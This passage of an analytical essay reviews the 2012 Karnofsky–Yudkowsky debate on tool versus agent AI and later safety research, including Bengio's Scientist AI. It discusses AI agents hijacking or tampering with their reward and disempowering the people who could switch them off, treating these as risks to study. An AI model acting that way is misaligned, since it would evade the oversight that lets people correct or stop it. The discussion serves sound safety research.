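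Hutter's later work is closer to Yudkowsky's view. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), which Hutter co-wrote, refers to AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking". In 2022 he, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne argued that, under mild assumptions, the policy with the highest long-term reward tampers with the reward mechanism. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, goes further, arguing that such an agent would have reason to disempower or eliminate the people who might switch it off. Yudkowsky's claim about AIXI has therefore held up better than his claim about what Hutter said. But this work is about agents, so it gives little support to Yudkowsky's remark that a tool designed by Hutter would kill him too.

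### The case for specialists

Yudkowsky used these examples to argue that his institute's research on Friendly AI would be needed whichever design was best. He thought most of it would carry over to a tool, because either kind of machine needs a predictive model of the world and some way of finding the user inside that model. Karnofsky had seemed to assume that the work would be wasted if a tool was the right design, and Tallinn had not objected. Yudkowsky compared this to thinking that someone who optimizes sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. If the machine never rewrote its own code, one part of the work would be unnecessary, and he would look less hard for people with experience in the mathematics of self-reference.

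By a specialist, Yudkowsky meant someone who reads AIXI's equations and sees that the machine will try to control its reward, or that it might drop an anvil on its own head because it does not represent itself as part of the world. A specialist would also compare the risks of different designs, for example how much safety people gain when a machine's plans have to go through a human. He admitted that he had given that question substantial thought and had not made much progress on answering it precisely.

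This is a large admission, since the value of sending plans through a human is most of what separates a tool from an agent. It suggests the question is hard enough to occupy somebody full-time, but it also means the institute's own specialist could not yet say how wrong Karnofsky was.

Karnofsky had hoped a tool could help so much with the theory of Friendliness that earlier work on it would become irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that it was not at all clear how to write a program that would knowably solve such philosophical problems when its programmers had not. He compared his field to GiveWell's, where donors who follow their feelings do not know what they are missing until someone explains marginal utility. The comparison is a fair argument for having experts, but whether the Singularity Institute should employ them was a separate question.

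### A 90% chance of disaster

The two men's roles were reversed when they discussed Friendly AI. Karnofsky thought the chance of disaster would still be more than 90% after a hundred experts had checked the design, though he admitted that he had no tight argument for that figure. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, who feared that a safety proof would contain a mistake or use the wrong definition of safety. Karnofsky added that the machine's model of the world might have a flaw that showed only after the machine had changed the world. He worried most about the lack of feedback, since complex plans that nobody can test usually fail.

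Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected proof to guarantee safety. He thought that proving an AI's goals stay stable when it rewrites itself gives the AI a chance of working, but that most of the safety comes from choosing the right thing to prove. If Karnofsky imagined researchers who ignored this, his 90% estimate of failure was too low. If not, Yudkowsky asked what Karnofsky could see now that all those experts would miss. He argued that human values are complicated, but not infinitely so, and that the number of traps is finite.

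Even if a design has a finite number of flaws, experts can fail to catch them all. If it has 50 independent flaws, any of which would be fatal, and the experts have a 95% chance of catching each one, the chance that they catch them all is 0.95^50, or about 8%. That leaves a 92% chance of disaster. If they have a 99% chance of catching each flaw, the chance of disaster falls to about 39%. Karnofsky's figure could therefore be right even if he had no special knowledge, but it depends on the number of flaws and the chance of catching each one, which nobody knew.

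A commenter asked whether the hundred experts were supposed to be highly confident that the design was safe or had only failed to find anything wrong with it. Yudkowsky said he had assumed the second. The commenter replied that Karnofsky then did not need to know of a flaw the experts had missed, but only to think that their failure to find one was weak evidence of safety. Others thought 90% was reasonable if people had a single chance to switch the machine on, but too high if they could first test its parts or run it in isolation.

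### Scientist AI

Nobody in 2012 had a worked-out theory of a powerful AI that was not an agent. Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has since made the most detailed attempt at one. He calls it "Scientist AI" and launched the nonprofit LawZero to build it, as Booth (2025) reported in *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes agency as resting on intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the means of affecting the world. It proposes limiting the last two while making the system as intelligent as possible. Yudkowsky could have objected that this much was still only a description in English, but the paper goes further.

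Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, go much further. Their predictor Q receives a context x and a statement y, and returns a probability Q(y | x). It should approximate P₀(y | x, D), the probability that a broad prior P₀ gives to y after conditioning on x and on a fixed data set D. They also specify several things that Karnofsky left open:

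- **What the data mean.** The data set records most text as a claim that somebody made, with its source and date. It states something as a fact only if it is a direct measurement, a computed result or a proof. The predictor can then estimate whether a claim is true without imitating the people who make it.
- **What training may reward.** Developers may not select a predictor because of what happens in the world after it gives its answers. This rules out training on users' approval, and even choosing between versions by how well their forecasts turn out once people have seen them.
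- **Forecasts that change the outcome.** The system calculates what would happen if it announced the probability q, and looks for a q that remains accurate once announced. If there are several, as with a self-fulfilling prophecy, separate code chooses between them by explicit, audited criteria and can prefer the safer one.
- **When to stay silent.** A guardrail estimates how much an answer would raise the log-odds of a harmful event H compared with giving no answer, and blocks it at a set threshold. Raising the chance of H from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7 to the log-odds, so a threshold of 0.5 would block that answer.

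The predictor addresses some of what Yudkowsky said about AIXI, because its statements are about the world rather than a sensor, and people can read them because they are in ordinary language. But the problem in his example of the grandmother's music recurs in the choice of H, the definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues concede that defining harm well enough to withstand optimization would "arguably already solve the alignment problem". They reply that H can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail, but if H leaves out music, the guardrail will let the destructive plan through.

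Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors, before training, in any group with similar error scores. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

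That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that the mistakes are independent. A predictor with one false belief about what harms people could make all 10,000 mistakes together. Bengio and colleagues say that the figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence, but they have no practical way to compute R or C. If R were one in a billion and training could multiply it by a billion, the theorem would guarantee nothing. They note that tests could refute a claim that R is small but could not establish it.

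LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as "a fundamental shift" in safe AI. The paper is more cautious, giving requirements for sorting claims from facts but no finished method, and its accuracy results hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. It also does not fully solve the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. The written safety case does not quite establish this, because it allows that a hidden optimizer could form inside the network and relies on such cases being rare.

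Critics of the 2025 proposal objected that a predictor that ignores its own influence will be less accurate, and the 2026 paper answers them directly in its treatment of self-affecting forecasts. Others expect the system to arrive too late, because leading AI models improve quickly and cost so much to match. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* makes the broader objection that the design neglects the consequences of its own success and will run into the same alignment failures as agents. This objection is most worrying for the part of the system that the formal argument doesn't cover. Bengio and colleagues specify a predictor, whereas Karnofsky wanted a planner, and they leave the search for good actions to outside code whose safety they have yet to analyse. Bengio told the interviewer Rob Wiblin that the world is "demanding and building" agents, and that his predictor could help to monitor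 them in the short term.

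## Why the institute had not addressed the idea, and how readers judged the reply

Karnofsky also thought that a group that had spent years on AI risk should have published something about tool AI. In the third part of *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, Yudkowsky answered that many people believe they know the obvious way to make AI safe, but they name different ways. Ray Kurzweil wanted to merge humans with AIs. Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted AIs that value a certain kind of complexity in what they observe. Ben Goertzel, J. Storrs Hall and Bill Hibbard had each called it silly to pursue Friendly AI when some other solution was obvious. The leading AI textbook, which Peter Norvig co-wrote, had three and a half pages on AI risk and didn't mention tool AI in them.

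None of these people had settled on tool AI, so Yudkowsky concluded that the idea was not obvious enough for the institute's silence about it to be negligent. Norvig's textbook left out Yudkowsky's own favourite idea, about how an AI might safely rewrite its code, but he had never told Norvig that this omission would make him distrust the whole book.

This is a good answer to a charge of negligence, but one commenter pointed out that Karnofsky's charge was milder: he had said the gap reflected on the institute's general competence. The answer also fits badly with Yudkowsky's case for specialists. If the world needs full-time experts because everyone else overlooks important designs, the experts can't excuse missing one on the grounds that others missed it too.

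Several readers attacked the list. One wrote that far more researchers had found tools an obvious approach than had ever found Friendly AI one, and named Terry Winograd, Roger Schank and Doug Lenat, who built early programs for handling language and common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky's test would therefore also have ruled out his own research. Another commenter said that Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, and Jeff Hawkins, who wrote a book on how the brain predicts, both thought tool AI the most likely route. Neither commenter quoted these researchers. Someone can build programs that answer questions, or expect others to, without proposing them as a solution to AI risk, so the names are better evidence that Yudkowsky's list was selective than that he was wrong.

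Another reader thought that an idea deserved more attention if nobody had considered it, since "Low-hanging fruit is seldom found near well-traveled paths." Someone replied that the institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had discussed the idea in conversation, but had not prioritized writing it up over other topics.

### What people had already written about oracles

The institute had already discussed AIs that only answer questions, known as oracles. In August 2008 Yudkowsky wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* that "Every now and then, someone proposes the Oracle AI strategy", before arguing against it. Muehlhauser published a taxonomy of oracle AIs on LessWrong on 8 March 2012, two months before Karnofsky's critique, according to the bibliography in Pablo's encyclopedia entry *Oracle AI*. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute had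 also examined oracles at length. They cautiously concluded that oracles were probably safer than AIs that act freely, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Oracle AI*.

A message titled *Re: Passive AI*, probably from December 2005, described something close to Karnofsky's plan even earlier. It was posted to SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed AI. Its writer imagined an oracle that would spend five seconds on a question, using only specified circuits and sources, and then print ten pages. People could ask it for cancer drugs, or for advice on developing more ambitious AI, before launching anything that might transform the world.

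This history makes Yudkowsky's defence awkward. He called Karnofsky's proposal a kind of oracle, and by his own account people had kept proposing oracles. If he was right, the idea was fairly obvious, although he could also say that he had addressed it in 2008. If Karnofsky was right that a tool is something different, the institute had indeed left it out, but the idea was also much harder to think of. One commenter told Karnofsky that he seemed to be the first person to draw the distinction, and that nobody could reasonably expect the institute to anticipate an argument that all its other critics had missed.

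### What software does by default

Karnofsky had told Tallinn that AI would naturally develop as a source of suggestions, because most software does. Yudkowsky replied that most lines of code don't make suggestions. Computers reallocate memory without the user's permission, and cars adjust their fuel mixture without the driver's approval. Factory robots move by themselves instead of flashing lights on a worker's bracelet to show where to reach. High-frequency trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky argued that people overestimate how common software that communicates with them is, because it's the software they notice.

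Yudkowsky explained that programmers include a human when the human's advice is worth the delay, which it usually is not. The main exceptions are tasks that AIs cannot yet do alone, such as proofs where a mathematician suggests the route and a program works through it.

A commenter doubted that these examples were agents in any sense that mattered. Most of them seemed to be neither tools nor agents by Karnofsky's definitions. The commenter proposed reserving "agent" for a system that chooses actions by how well they serve its goals, without a user's approval, because such a system would be especially likely to become dangerous as it grew more powerful. Under this definition, even a self-driving car could be fairly tool-like, since a person chooses the destination and accepts the route, and the car then follows narrow rules. The car would be acting more like an agent if it made an emergency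 swerve that nobody could describe in advance.

Another reader thought this was plainly wrong about robots and trading programs. A welding robot moves three millimetres to the left rather than recommending the move, and a trading program looks for trades that increase profit. In this reader's view, their stupidity was the only reason to hesitate over calling them agent AIs.

Yudkowsky's examples refute the claim that most software gives advice. They are weaker evidence about AGI, because engineers can describe in advance what a fuel controller may do and can limit the damage if it fails. The first commenter also noticed that Yudkowsky's rule about trade-offs could favour Karnofsky. If it is very hard to make an AGI produce plans that people like, then people can still tell whether they like a plan when the machine cannot, so their approval would be worth waiting for.

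### Drones, chatbots and coding agents

One commenter suggested testing the dispute by watching military drones for a decade. A remotely piloted drone corresponds to a tool, and one that carries out a mission alone corresponds to an agent. If autonomous drones were killing people in ten years, this would show that people given a tool will turn it into an agent.

The commenter's reason was Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when one part of it becomes faster. Suppose that the human takes 10% of the time and the machine takes 90%. If the machine becomes s times faster, the whole process takes

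T(s) = 0.1 + 0.9/s

of its original time. With a machine 10 times faster, the process is only about 5 times faster, and the human now accounts for more than half of the time. With a machine 100 times faster the human accounts for about 92% of it, and no machine can make the process more than 10 times faster while the human's part stays the same. Each improvement to the machine therefore makes it more tempting to remove the human.

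In November 2021 Gwern, who claimed the drone prediction as his own, wrote on LessWrong that events had confirmed it. He said that fully autonomous drones might already have killed people in Libya, and that the US Department of Defense had retreated from its promise that humans would always authorise such actions. One possible case in Libya is weak evidence for the prediction. The retreat from the promise is better evidence, because the prediction was meant to test whether people would keep humans in control. Gwern added that since GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the distinction between tools and agents had come to seem unclear, and agency seemed hard to keep out of any capable system.

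Chat assistants then became Karnofsky's best evidence, because they answered questions on almost any subject and left the user to act. West (2023), in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, revisited Karnofsky's claim that a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work". One commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI systems had become more general than supporters of tools expected but were "extremely non-agentic". This commenter had expected so much general ability to require agency. Another expected people to build agents unless they coordinated to avoid it, and promised to admit being very wrong if the best systems were still basically autocomplete five years later.

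That concession now looks unlikely to be needed. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into a different programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Karnofsky's supporters can reply that a human was still supervising, and they can also cite Google DeepMind. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the production code there, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

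But a human can steer an AI without taking every action. A coding agent edits files and runs programs between instructions, whereas Karnofsky's tool would only have displayed its proposed changes. The other 12% or so of DeepMind's changes did not need a human to steer or contribute. Karnofsky was right that a very general AI could first reach the public as something like a tool, but Yudkowsky was also right that developers would not leave it that way once the drawbacks of human involvement outweighed its benefits. Most of DeepMind's work has evidently not reached that point yet.

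### Competition from agents

Some readers thought *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* had left out the best objection. One commenter wrote that even if someone could build a safe tool, somebody else would soon build an agent, and that this seemed a bigger problem than all of Yudkowsky's technical concerns. Another argued that software products usually win by reaching the market first, so a team that slows down to keep humans involved may lose to one that doesn't, and then the safety of its design no longer matters.

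This objection is that a tool might be safe, but the safety will not last. Commenters under *Dreams of Friendliness* had already argued about it. One predicted that an oracle's owner would be overrun by somebody else's robot army while the oracle screamed to be let out of its box. A second asked why an oracle would scream if it did not care about the outcome. The reply was that it would not need to care, because its owner would ask how to survive and it would truthfully recommend running 300,000 lines of code for an agent.

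Gwern later developed the economic side, arguing that tools would be not only slower than agents but also less intelligent and less valuable. Tallinn's warning about a "master program" instead concerned how easily someone could convert a particular tool into an agent, and competition gives people a reason to do so.

One reader conceded that the same objection applies to Friendly AI, because a reckless team could finish first. But the reader argued that a Friendly agent that came first and improved itself rapidly could stop later dangerous projects, whereas a tool could only advise people on how to stop them, and a reckless agent might act before they could respond. This argument depends on the rapid self-improvement that the institute expected and Karnofsky doubted. Another commenter pointed out that people could use a safe tool to design a safer agent, which was close to what Karnofsky had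 proposed. Competition is therefore a strong objection to relying on tools permanently, but a weaker one to using them first.

### How readers received the essay

Readers liked the reply's tone. One joked that Yudkowsky was starting to write more like a Friendly AI, and another agreed that the tone deserved praise. A third asked whether an AI bent on turning the world into paperclips wouldn't write in the same style in Yudkowsky's position.

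Readers were less happy with the length. One commenter condensed the essay into a list of short points, and Yudkowsky endorsed the summary, which led someone to ask whether the essay was ten times too long. Others had trouble judging the argument. A self-described bystander felt like someone watching a political debate, whose opinion shifted after each sensible-sounding point. Another reader thought this was a particular problem because Yudkowsky was arguing that people need technical skill to judge the question, and readers without it could only go by his presentation.

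The most substantial complaint came from a commenter, Vaniver, who thought Yudkowsky had missed the point by continuing to talk about agents. Vaniver took a tool to be a decision-support system for a limited problem, such as choosing a route or a medical treatment, which people can test until they trust it. Someone replied that Karnofsky had told Tallinn he was talking about AGI, and quoted their exchange. In it, Karnofsky said he did not think of his machine as necessarily narrow, and Tallinn then proposed assuming a full AGI, able to do every intellectual task better than the best human teams. The next commenter was not sure Karnofsky had accepted this definition. Karnofsky also kept returning to Google Maps, so readers understandably thought he meant something more modest.

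A commenter in the same discussion suggested that a better way to persuade people like Karnofsky was to start with a safe program and add complications until its safety was no longer clear. The example was a program that gives schoolchildren career advice, which seems harmless when one child uses it. Once every child uses it, advising too many to study medicine lowers doctors' earnings, so the program has to choose which children to steer towards medicine. It still only gives advice, which any child can ignore, but a child or parent reading a single recommendation cannot see the program's effect on the whole labour market. The example does not depend on superintelligence, and it shows what can go wrong with a tool more clearly than most of Yudkowsky's do.

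### Muehlhauser's response and Karnofsky's closing comment

Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, answered Karnofsky's other criticisms on 10 July 2012. He accepted many of the complaints about the institute's past competence and agreed that its arguments were often vague. On tools he mostly repeated Yudkowsky but went further, saying they were not "that much safer" than agents. He also briefly raised the competition objection, that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. (If each of seven teams independently had a 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all seven would is 0.9^7, or about 48%.) He acknowledged that Karnofsky had not claimed that building tools would be enough.

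Muehlhauser then argued that Karnofsky's first objection, that even a carefully checked Friendly AI would probably end in disaster, depended on the second. He said the institute already agreed that Friendly AI was very hard, but that if tools were not a better option, trying to build it was still better than not trying. Karnofsky disagreed, saying there might be safer approaches that the institute had not thought of, including some that only future technology would make possible. He believed the institute was promoting a method more dangerous than ordinary software development. Muehlhauser answered that a self-improving agent was only one approach under consideration, and that comparing approaches would be part of a Friendly AI team's work.

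Karnofsky gave his final response to Yudkowsky's essay in a comment under it, around the start of August. He thought they had different intuitions about whether tools were feasible, safe and useful, and he saw no clear way to settle the disagreement when so many details of the technology were unknown.

He read Yudkowsky's points about overlapping skills and the need for specialists as a claim that the institute deserved money even if tools were the best approach. He was not convinced, because he thought that if AGI came from ordinary software development, its safety would depend mainly on how careful and competent its developers were, and it was unclear what an outside team of Friendliness specialists would add. The institute might do good in other ways, such as raising awareness or building an AGI itself, but then a donor would need stronger evidence that it was an exceptional organisation.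 Muehlhauser's defence had the same problem, since describing the institute's mission more broadly made it harder for a donor to tell whether it was succeeding.

Karnofsky agreed that the institute could not answer every possible criticism, but he thought it should anticipate the stronger ones. Whether it should have addressed tool AI therefore depended on how good the idea was, which was also in dispute.

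Karnofsky finished by answering two objections from readers. The first was that tools were incoherent or the same as oracles. He rejected this but admitted that he had had limited success in making the distinction precise. The second was that agents would outcompete tools. He replied that tools were probably a faster way to develop a useful AGI than anything that depended on a theory of Friendliness, and that if they were not, he thought the institute's theory would probably be of little value as well. This is a fair reply to the institute, whose careful agent would also have to compete with reckless ones, but it does not show that tools could withstand competition. Karnofsky added that the institute's official responses had not taken up either objection, apparently overlooking Muehlhauser's seventh team.

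### Karnofsky's later views

Karnofsky remained doubtful about the institute's strategy. In October 2013 he met Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser, Dario Amodei and the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014). He asked whether the institute's technical work would help produce good outcomes from AI, and whether it was attracting the right people. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of handing safety results to someone else's nearly finished AGI project, because its developers would have needed to consider safety from the beginning. Steinhardt was less convinced. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later developers could add it to a project.

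By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled guessing that AI experts had strong reasons not to worry and simply weren't bothering to explain them. He had thought the difference between tools and agents was a good candidate for such a reason. He gave up this guess, though not necessarily the idea that a safe tool was possible, after getting to know AI researchers better, seeing how they received Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and hearing reports of a safety conference in Puerto Rico.

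Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, which builds AI agents. In an interview with Wiblin, he said humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but he put the odds of a good outcome at roughly even. He also rejected the idea that AI developers all wish they could slow down and are racing only because their rivals are.
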